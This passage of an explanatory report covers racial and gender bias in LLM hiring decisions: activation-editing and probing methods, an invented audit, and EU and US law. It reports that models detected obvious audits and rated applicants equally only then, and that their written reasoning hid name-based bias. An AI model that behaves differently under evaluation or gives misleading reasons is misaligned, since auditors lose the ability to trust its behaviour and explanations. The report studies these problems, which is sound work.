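The researchers then looked for the part of the activation responsible, using distributed alignment search. In one of their examples, Gemma admits Scott, who has good grades, but would reject him if his name were Deandre. The search works as follows:

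1. Run the model on Scott's profile with the name changed to Deandre, and record the answer ("no").
2. Run it on Scott's original profile and on the profile of a different applicant called Deandre, who has poor grades. Keep the last token's activation from each run, t for Scott and s for Deandre.
3. Choose a candidate subspace, meaning a set of directions, and replace the part of t that lies in it with the same part of s.
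4. Adjust the subspace until the model's answers match those from the first step across many such pairs.

With P as the projection onto the subspace, the third step is

h′ = (t − Pt) + Ps

A subspace that also carried Deandre's grades would often give the wrong answer, so the search tends to select one that carries only the effect of the name. Gemma's best subspaces had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions and gave the right answer about 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

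Nguyen and Tan removed the differences between applicants in two ways. In averaging, they replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average across races, much like affine editing in many dimensions. In projection, they deleted that component.

| Model and task | Bias score before | After averaging | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 0 (rejected everyone) |
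| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | 0 (rejected everyone) |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and by just under 38% in hiring. It overshot slightly in admissions, where the model then accepted 62.8% of Black applicants and 57.5% of White ones. Averaging made LLaMA's hiring decisions more biased.

The subspaces worked in some new settings but not others. Averaging within Gemma's admissions subspace cut bias in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. But when admissions profiles were bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. A subspace learned from lists did reduce bias on paragraphs. When profiles stated the applicant's race, averaging within the subspace lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire activation lowered it almost as much, so the improvement may not have come from anything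 specific to race.

### Realistic hiring prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested larger models on real résumés from the IT sector, varying the names and pronouns and asking the models whether to interview the applicant. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no racial or gender gap.

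The gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Cutting phrases such as "from all backgrounds", which appears in Meta's description of its culture, left the gaps about the same size.

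The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. It accepted one of them under the name Tamika Williams for 20 years of IT experience and leadership, but rejected it under the name Todd Baker, partly for an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. An employer who read only the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the name mattered. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés, found that asking for reasons even tended to increase bias, though the effect varied by model.

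Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open-weight models, using directions computed from a separate synthetic dataset of decisions about hiring, credit and similar matters. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each value by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length 1. They then applied affine editing along one direction for race and one for gender, at every layer and token. The gaps between groups typically fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5.

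The edit also worked when the résumé gave no name. Instead, the résumé listed membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signalled a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the gap, even though the directions it removed came from other texts.

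The costs differed by model. MMLU, in the table below, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Interview rate with realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

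Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising only the disfavoured group's rate raises the average by 6 points. Even gaps of that size for both race and gender would account for only 12 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The edit seems to have raised this model's interview rates for all groups.

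Plain projection did far more damage. It worked on Mistral and Gemma-2, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations are the cause. If both groups score far from zero along a direction, setting the score to zero changes every applicant's score by a large amount, whereas the midpoint stays between the two groups.

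### Why the two studies differ

Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred from invented scenarios to real résumés, while Nguyen and Tan's subspace failed when the prompt changed from a paragraph to a list. No experiment has tested the differences between the studies one at a time, but the methods suggest an explanation. Nguyen and Tan fitted a 500-dimensional subspace to one prompt format, at the token where the model is about to answer. A subspace that large can easily pick up details of the format or of the decision itself, and replacing those details in a new format could push every answer towards "no". Karvonen and Marks used an average difference over all tokens and many scenarios, which can fit far fewer such details. Model size may also matter, since Nguyen and Tan's models were much smaller.

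A gap in interview rates below 1 point is also not directly comparable to a 57% reduction in Nguyen and Tan's score. Suppose that changing the name from White to Black turns 10 rejections into acceptances and 10 acceptances into rejections. The gap is 0, but Nguyen and Tan's score would count all 20 changed decisions.

The direction of the bias also differed, with Gemma 2B favouring White and Asian applicants and the larger models favouring Black ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) discusses one proposed explanation, that training on human feedback overcorrects for older patterns that favoured men. Overcorrection could plausibly affect race too. The prompts may also have contributed, since all of those in Karvonen and Marks's study warned against bias and Nguyen and Tan's baseline prompts did not. But adding such a warning made Gemma 2B's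 bias worse in some cases, so the same instruction can affect two models differently.

Later studies partly support these findings. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave five models 60 Japanese-format résumés and found that those with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3. Telling the models to ignore gender barely reduced the gap, but removing the names nearly eliminated it. They did not test internal editing. Results can also depend on the task. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models' pay recommendations favoured men.

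A race direction can change a model's decisions even when those decisions show no racial gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found no such gap in models' mortgage decisions, but adding a race direction reversed many of them, with opposite patterns in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

### What the edit removed

Karvonen and Marks offer the college result as their strongest evidence that the models inferred race, because removing a direction learned from other texts reduced the gap between colleges. This rules out an edit that only blocked particular names. But Black names also suggest a lower social class to many readers, and a historically Black college may suggest membership of a disadvantaged group. Removing a direction for either class or disadvantage would reduce the gaps between both names and colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal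 prestige and region as well as race. The controls suggested for steering, such as directions for class and region, would help separate these explanations.

"Race subspace" is too specific a name for what Nguyen and Tan found. They searched for whatever changes the model's decision when one name replaces another. The names differed in race, but also in gender and probably in perceived class and how foreign they sound. The subspace could contain all of these to the extent that they affected the answer.

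The edits may not have removed all information about race, either. Karvonen and Marks say they aim to neutralise race's influence on decisions rather than erase the concept from the model. Their rescaled direction generally differs from the plain difference in means, so the two groups' average activations may still differ after the edit, and a new probe might still distinguish the groups. An employer could reasonably accept this if the decisions were fair, but should not describe the model as unable to recognise race.

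A better test of the edit would compare each edited decision with the model's decision on the same résumé without a name. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for instructions such as "ignore race and gender". The instructions mostly reduced bias, but they made the model's answers less similar to those it gave when it lacked the information. The higher interview rates in Gemma-3 12B are a reason to check whether an internal edit has the same fault.

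### When removal discards relevant information

Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men applying for a care job have nursing experience. One value in the activation is 10 for people with the experience and 0 for the rest, and another records gender. The first value therefore averages 8 for women and 2 for men. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it lowers the value by 3 for women and raises it by 3 for men. The last column shows an eraser that compares women only with men who have the same experience.

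| Applicant | Experience value | After LEACE | After comparing like with like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nursing experience | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Man, nursing experience | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Woman, none | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Man, none | 0 | 3 | 0 |

LEACE has introduced a bias by making a male nurse appear more experienced than a female nurse with the same record. With the other eraser, the two appear equally experienced, but a probe can still predict that someone with nursing experience is probably a woman.

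He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no eraser can avoid this choice. Let β be the share of women with the experience minus the share of men with it. If women and men with the same experience have the same average activation, then

average for women − average for men = β × (average with experience − average without)

The left side is zero only if β is zero or the average activation no longer depends on experience. An eraser therefore has to leave gender partly predictable overall, leave it predictable among people with the same experience, or remove the linear information about experience.

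He and colleagues demonstrated the problem on embeddings of chest X-rays. They wanted to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. LEACE made the collapsed lung harder to detect, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that compared patients within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy. These were image networks, but the proof applies to any activations.

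This is less of a problem for Karvonen and Marks's method, because their synthetic dataset presents the same scenarios with different demographics, so nursing experience should mostly cancel out of the average difference. Nursing experience could still affect an individual applicant's score along the direction, and the edit would then change how the model treats that experience. Removing more directions raises the risk. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) removed 50 directions in its main experiments and reports that the number removed affects both fairness and accuracy.

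Sometimes the category itself is relevant. A model that helps a doctor assess a patient's abdominal pain needs information about whether the patient could be pregnant, and erasing gender might weaken that information. For a trans man, the recorded gender may be a poor guide to whether he could be pregnant, so the model needs his specific clinical history more than the label. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that attributes can be entangled with content a task requires, and that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

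Qualifications that correlate with a group are the difficult cases in hiring. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) corrected decisions in a standard income dataset by neutralising explicit stand-ins for sex. The ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable outcomes rose from 0.08 to 0.45, well below the common threshold of 0.80, because education and hours worked also differed between the sexes. Erasing those as well would bring the ratio closer to 1 but would also stop the model from rewarding education.

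A résumé line about leading a chapter of the National Society of Black Engineers indicates both race and leadership. An employer could test the removal of a race direction from the model by comparing three versions of the résumé: one with this line, one with an equivalent post in a general engineering society, and one with neither. If the removal succeeds, the model should rate the applicant equally with either post, and higher than with neither.

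## What an audit can conclude from a probe

An auditor checking whether a hiring model discriminates by race can make claims of very different strength, and a good probe score supports only the weakest. The table below lists these claims from weakest to strongest. The last column gives a way each claim can be false even if the auditor has established the previous one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
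|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the label | High accuracy on new names and CVs, and accuracy near guessing on shuffled labels | The probe has memorised the training names |
| Named correlates do not explain the score | Edits that change class or region but leave the label alone | The probe mostly reads perceived class |
| The reading holds across cues and wordings | Tests on names, colleges, memberships and several CV formats | The probe works only on names |
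| The model uses the information in this decision | Name swaps, and an edit inside the model that reduces their effect | Later layers ignore what the probe reads |
| The use is discriminatory | A legal or ethical standard, and facts about the job and the applicants | The model uses gender only to write "she" in a summary for the recruiter |

An auditor can show that names change a model's decisions by swapping the names and counting how many decisions change, which doesn't require a probe. She needs an internal measurement only to identify which information in the model produced the change.

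### An invented audit of a CV-screening model

Suppose a company sells a model that reads a CV and answers "interview" or "reject", and gives an auditor its weights. She writes 2,000 CVs for invented applicants and makes two versions of each, one with a typically White American name and one with a typically Black American name. Her results are:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on names it was not trained on | 94% correct, against 51% with shuffled labels |
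| Class cues changed, name kept | Probe score moves by 30% of the gap between the groups |
| Same edit, after retraining the probe on balanced CVs | Score moves by 5% of the gap; accuracy on names is 91% |
| Colleges and memberships in place of names | 82% correct |
| Interview rate with White and Black names | 30.0% and 26.0% |
| Same, after erasing the race direction | 27.8% and 27.0% |
| Same, after erasing a class direction | 29.1% and 26.0% |
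| Same, after erasing random directions | Gap stays between 3.8 and 4.2 points |

The first probe decoded the label but failed the test for correlates. The auditor had trained it on a public collection of CVs in which applicants with Black names more often came from poor neighbourhoods, and the probe had learned to use the neighbourhood. Retraining it on CVs without that pattern mostly solved the problem but lowered its accuracy by three points.

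The retrained probe also worked on historically Black colleges and professional associations, though less well. The auditor should test subtler cues too. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), language models inferred applicants' ethnocultural groups from de-identified résumés. Every model was always right when the cues were most obvious, but accuracy ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 across models when the cues were subtlest. An audit that used only the most obvious cues would have found no difference between the models.

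The name swaps changed 200 of the 2,000 decisions. In 140 cases the model selected only the applicant with the White name for an interview, and in 60 only the one with the Black name. The difference of 80 decisions is the 4-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The auditor also swapped one White name for another, which changed 110 decisions, 57 in one direction and 53 in the other. Many of the 200 changes may therefore come from the model's sensitivity to any change of name, but that sensitivity would not produce a difference of 80.

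For the erasure test, she computed the race direction from separate invented CVs. The 0.8-point gap that remained after she erased it could be due to chance. Erasing the class direction narrowed the gap by only 0.9 points, so the race direction contains something that affects the decision and is mostly absent from the class direction.

Finally, she added the same middle-class background to both versions of every CV, and the gap in the unedited model narrowed from 4 points to 3. Part of the effect of a Black name therefore seems to come from the class background the model associates with it. Since accounts of race differ on whether to subtract that part, she reports both figures.

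### What she may report

The audit can conclude that, on 2,000 invented CVs, replacing a typically White name with a typically Black one lowered the interview rate from 30% to 26%, and that erasing a direction learned from such names reduced the gap to 0.8 percentage points.

They do not support this one: "The model identifies Black applicants with 94% accuracy and rejects them because of their race."

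The 94% accuracy is for invented CVs with distinctive names. If only 30% of real applicants have a name or other cue that the probe can detect, and it is at chance for the rest, its overall accuracy will be about 63% for two groups of equal size. The probe would also be predicting the race that a name suggests, which may differ from how the applicant identifies.

"Because of their race" is wrong for most of the rejections. The model rejected 1,480 CVs with Black names, but it rejected 1,340 of the same CVs with White names too. Changing the name changed the decision for only 140, or about 9%. Even for those, the evidence doesn't establish that race was the reason, since the direction might also represent how foreign or unusual a name sounds. The auditor could test that with unusual White names.

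The fifth claim needs facts that none of these tests provide: what the job requires, how the employer uses the model's answers, and which standard applies. The auditor can still call a 4-point penalty for a name unfair, but she should present that as her judgement and give her reason, for example that a name has no bearing on how well someone does the job.

### When a probe finds nothing

If the probe had scored 52%, the company might have wanted to advertise the model as blind to race. Hai and Li open their paper with an auditor in this position, who has to decide whether a low score means that the model does not encode the attribute or that the probe failed to detect it. The probe may have failed because too few of the texts contain a cue, because the auditor read the wrong layer or token, or because the model holds the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

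The probe's label may also be wrong. A model that marks down names it treats as foreign could penalise both Nigerian and Polish applicants, and a probe for "Black" would capture this pattern poorly. A model can also disadvantage a group without representing it. For example, it might mark down anyone who lives more than 20 miles from the office, in a city where most Black residents live that far away. In the auditor's data, every address appears once with each kind of name, so neither the probe nor the name swaps would reveal the problem.

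An auditor can make a null result more informative by planting an effect of known size and checking that her method finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Their method did detect the disparities they planted, at roughly the right size, which makes it less likely that the null result came from a method too weak to find an effect.

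The models nearly always detected an audit when its purpose was obvious. They gave equal ratings to two applications that differed in only one detail, whether that detail was race or a hobby. Such a tie may show only that the model detected two copies of the same application. Being listed first also helped candidates as much as belonging to any demographic group did, so an auditor who compares applicants side by side has to vary their order.

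Internal readings could help an audit, because a model that behaves well in an obvious test may still process race in a way that affects its decisions in other settings. Karvonen and Marks looked for features related to race or gender among those that most affected a model's yes-or-no decision. Models with more of these features tended to show more bias when later given realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks call the correlation suggestive, but it is too early to use it to decide whether a model is biased.

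### What laboratories and outside auditors can examine

A company that sells access to its model only through a website or programming interface does not normally provide its activations. Karvonen and Marks, for example, could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only by examining their answers.

It is uncertain how many laboratories or outside auditors probed models for demographic attributes in 2025 and 2026, since a company can probe its own model without publishing the result. The usual documentation does not require disclosure. *Position* (2026) compares several documentation formats and finds that model cards, the standard summaries that accompany a model, encourage fairness reporting only in general terms. It proposes "Fairness Cards" that would also disclose the families of prompts, the variation between repeated runs, the refusals and the scoring method. A probe result would need further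 details, including the layer, the source of the labels and the texts used to define the direction.

Proposals for wider disclosure differ in what information they would make available. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) asks companies to disclose which social groups their users belong to, how their systems store information and personalise replies, and how people use them. These disclosures would help an auditor choose realistic tests but would not let her train a probe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers safety and security practices at leading AI companies, lists deep and secure access to information as part of a rigorous audit.

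Plaintiffs might also use probes in lawsuits. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes a hypothetical case against an employer whose AI tool screens written applications and video interviews. The plaintiffs can't afford to train a comparable model, so they ask for access to the employer's in order to fine-tune it or probe its internal representations to find a version that discriminates less.

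### Sensitive data in the European Union

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as quoted in Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?*, restricts the use of "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions" and other sensitive data, including data about health and sexual orientation. Gender and nationality are not on the list, but a text about either can reveal information that is, such as a person's ethnic origin or medical history.

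The EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some officials to publish declarations that named their partners, and a partner's name can indicate someone's sexual orientation. The court held that data count as sensitive if they are liable to reveal such information indirectly, according to the law firm Matheson in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

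The judgment was not about AI, and its application to activations is a matter of inference. The answer probably depends on whose data the auditor uses and what she does with them:

- The invented applicants in the audit are not real people, so their CVs and activations are not personal data.
- If she runs a race or party probe on a real applicant's CV and records the reading beside the applicant's name, she has very likely processed sensitive data, even if the reading is wrong.
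- If a company runs a hiring model on the same CV and nobody trains a probe, the activations may still reveal ethnic origin to anyone who looks. A broad reading of the judgment could cover them. But it could also cover the name at the top of the CV, and so nearly every program that handles job applications.

The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including storage, retrieval and use. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that has memorised personal data is itself personal data. That argument concerns what the weights retain from training, so it does not settle whether the activations a model computes from a new CV are personal data.

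The EU's AI Act makes an exception for testing systems for bias. The exception was originally in Article 10(5) and applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that sell software for screening job applicants. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a and extended the exception to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

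Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if six conditions are met:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits on re-use and strong privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes, protect the data.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
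4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The first condition matters most for probes. The hypothetical audit used synthetic CVs to measure the effect of names, so the company could hardly claim to need data on real applicants' race for that purpose. It might need real data to find the rule about distance from the office, because only real addresses would show whom the rule affects.

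The fourth condition could keep an outside auditor from seeing the data, and Article 4a gives permission to providers and deployers but does not mention auditors. A company might have to run the test itself and give the auditor only the totals. An auditor working under the company's instructions might argue that she is not another party, but following those instructions would make her less independent.

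Article 4a also covers only the testing and correction of bias, so it would not allow a company to use inferred race or politics to choose among applicants. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The high-risk duties for hiring systems, which include examining data for bias, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For the organisations and systems that the amendment added, the permission creates no duty to test.

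### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not mention political affiliation, so someone who showed that a model gives lower scores to Republicans would have to rely on another law.

Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice, such as a test, disproportionately harms a group. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* notes that lawyers usually apply disparate impact to AI because it is hard to attribute intent to a model. Some argue, though, that using an algorithm that takes a protected attribute as an input should count as disparate treatment. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) extends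 this concern to language models whose inputs reveal group membership, and calls for more legal scholarship on the question.

If a model treats two CVs differently when only the names differ, that looks like evidence of disparate treatment, but the company may not have known about the difference, let alone wanted it. A probe cannot show intent either, because it measures what a model's activations contain. A company that read the audit and kept using the model unchanged would be in a weaker position to deny intent.

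The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

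Probe accuracy contributes little to the first step, which depends on how the practice affects real applicants. A common rule of thumb, from 1978 federal guidelines, treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. In the name swaps, the ratio of the rates is 26 to 30, or 0.87, so a penalty caused by the name alone could go unnoticed under this rule. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that plaintiffs can also compare the outputs of competing algorithms, without identifying which inputs stand in for race.

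Erasure may be more useful at the third step. If the edited model predicts job performance as well as the original and has less impact on real applicants, it could be the equally effective alternative. The invented audit didn't measure either.

The Office of Legal Counsel wants to narrow all three steps. In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, it concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. The office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, presume that selection procedures are job-related, and require strong proof that the specific practice caused the disparity.

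The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a judicial finding nor a change in legislation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. People can still bring private claims and claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

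*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends disparate-impact law as a check on automated hiring. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the law rightly judges any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel replies, in effect, that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to balance their numbers.

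That disagreement directly affects erasure. Under the opinion, even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer who erases a race direction could answer that the edit stops the model from reacting to names and makes it treat every applicant the same way. But the employer needed race labels to find the direction, and someone might sue if the edit lowered one group's interview rate, as it did for White names in the invented audit. An employer who documents the effect of name swaps before making the edit has a better defence than one who starts from a hiring target.

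Some of these questions may reach the courts through a case against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. The ruling allows the claims to proceed but does not establish that the software discriminated.

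### Does a probe reinforce the category?

Some critics object to building race and gender probes at all. A probe sorts everyone into the categories its builder chose, and a display such as "female, 94%" can make a contested classification look like a measurement. If the probe learned stereotypes, the display repeats them as percentages. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) reports similar concerns from participants at a 2025 workshop on chatbots' models of their users, who said that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight and that simple interfaces can obscure a complicated system.

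The usual reply is that measuring a disparity between groups requires labels for the groups, and this seems right. An auditor who refused to call any name Black or White would never have found the 4-point gap, and the model would have gone on producing it. But the argument justifies less than people sometimes claim, because the audit needed labels for names on invented CVs, not for any real person.

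To measure a hiring model's effect on real applicants, auditors need demographic data about them. Asking applicants their race is usually better than inferring it with a probe, because the probe and the hiring model may make mistakes that follow the same stereotypes. Self-reported data may become harder to get in the United States, where the EEOC has voted to propose ending the reports that employers file on their workforce's demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. If employers stop collecting this information, auditors will have more reason to infer it.

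### Could it become a tool for profiling?

A company could run the auditor's probe on every customer. Weaver quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's chatbot that uses a friendly conversation to work out how much a buyer is ready to spend. A government could also use a probe for political party on its critics, and the probe's frequent errors could harm the people it misclassified.

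Defenders can reply that language models already make profiling easy without a probe. *DAIQ* (2025) tests 18 models for their tendency to guess users' demographics from questions that contain no explicit cue, and *Beyond the Name* got its guesses from résumés by prompting alone. *DAIQ* also finds that instructing models to abstain substantially reduces their guesses. But that instruction governs what a model writes, and someone with access to the activations might still use a probe to read information that the model declines to state.

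An auditor can limit the risk by testing on invented people, publishing only group results and withholding the trained probe. These steps would not stop a company from training its own probe, which takes little more than a labelled dataset and an open-weight model. So restrictions on using inferred traits probably matter more than keeping the method secret.

Another proposal from the workshop would let users see the traits a system infers about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues' dashboard does this, and also lets users correct the inferences. Some of the 19 students who tried it felt surveilled, but one said of the model's profile of its user, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". However, a company has to probe for a trait before it can display it. If the chatbot doesn't use race in its replies, a dashboard that displays users' race creates a sensitive record for no benefit. Asking users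 to opt in would reduce this problem.

### Who should choose the categories

An audit for compliance with Title VII has to cover race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, whatever the auditor thinks of those concepts. But the statute doesn't list the races, and official lists change over time and differ between countries. A Slovak employer could pass an audit built on American names and the labels "Black" and "White" even if its model rejected Roma applicants.

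Letting the company choose the categories is risky, because it can pick ones on which its model does well. An auditor paid by the company has some of the same incentive. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this payment arrangement as a risk and calls for alternatives.

People who face discrimination often know which cues lead to it. Roma applicants might point to a surname, an address in a settlement or a segregated school that an outsider would overlook. They can also say when a label is insulting or groups together people whom employers treat differently. But members of a group don't all agree. Some may want a separate category so that their treatment becomes visible, while others may fear what an employer or the state would do with it.

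A regulator could reasonably set the minimum categories, with affected groups able to add to them and object before testing starts. The auditor would then choose the kind of label that suits the question, such as ascription when studying how an employer reacts to a CV. She should also publish any proposed categories she left out, with her reasons, because small groups are the easiest to drop when there are too few texts to test.
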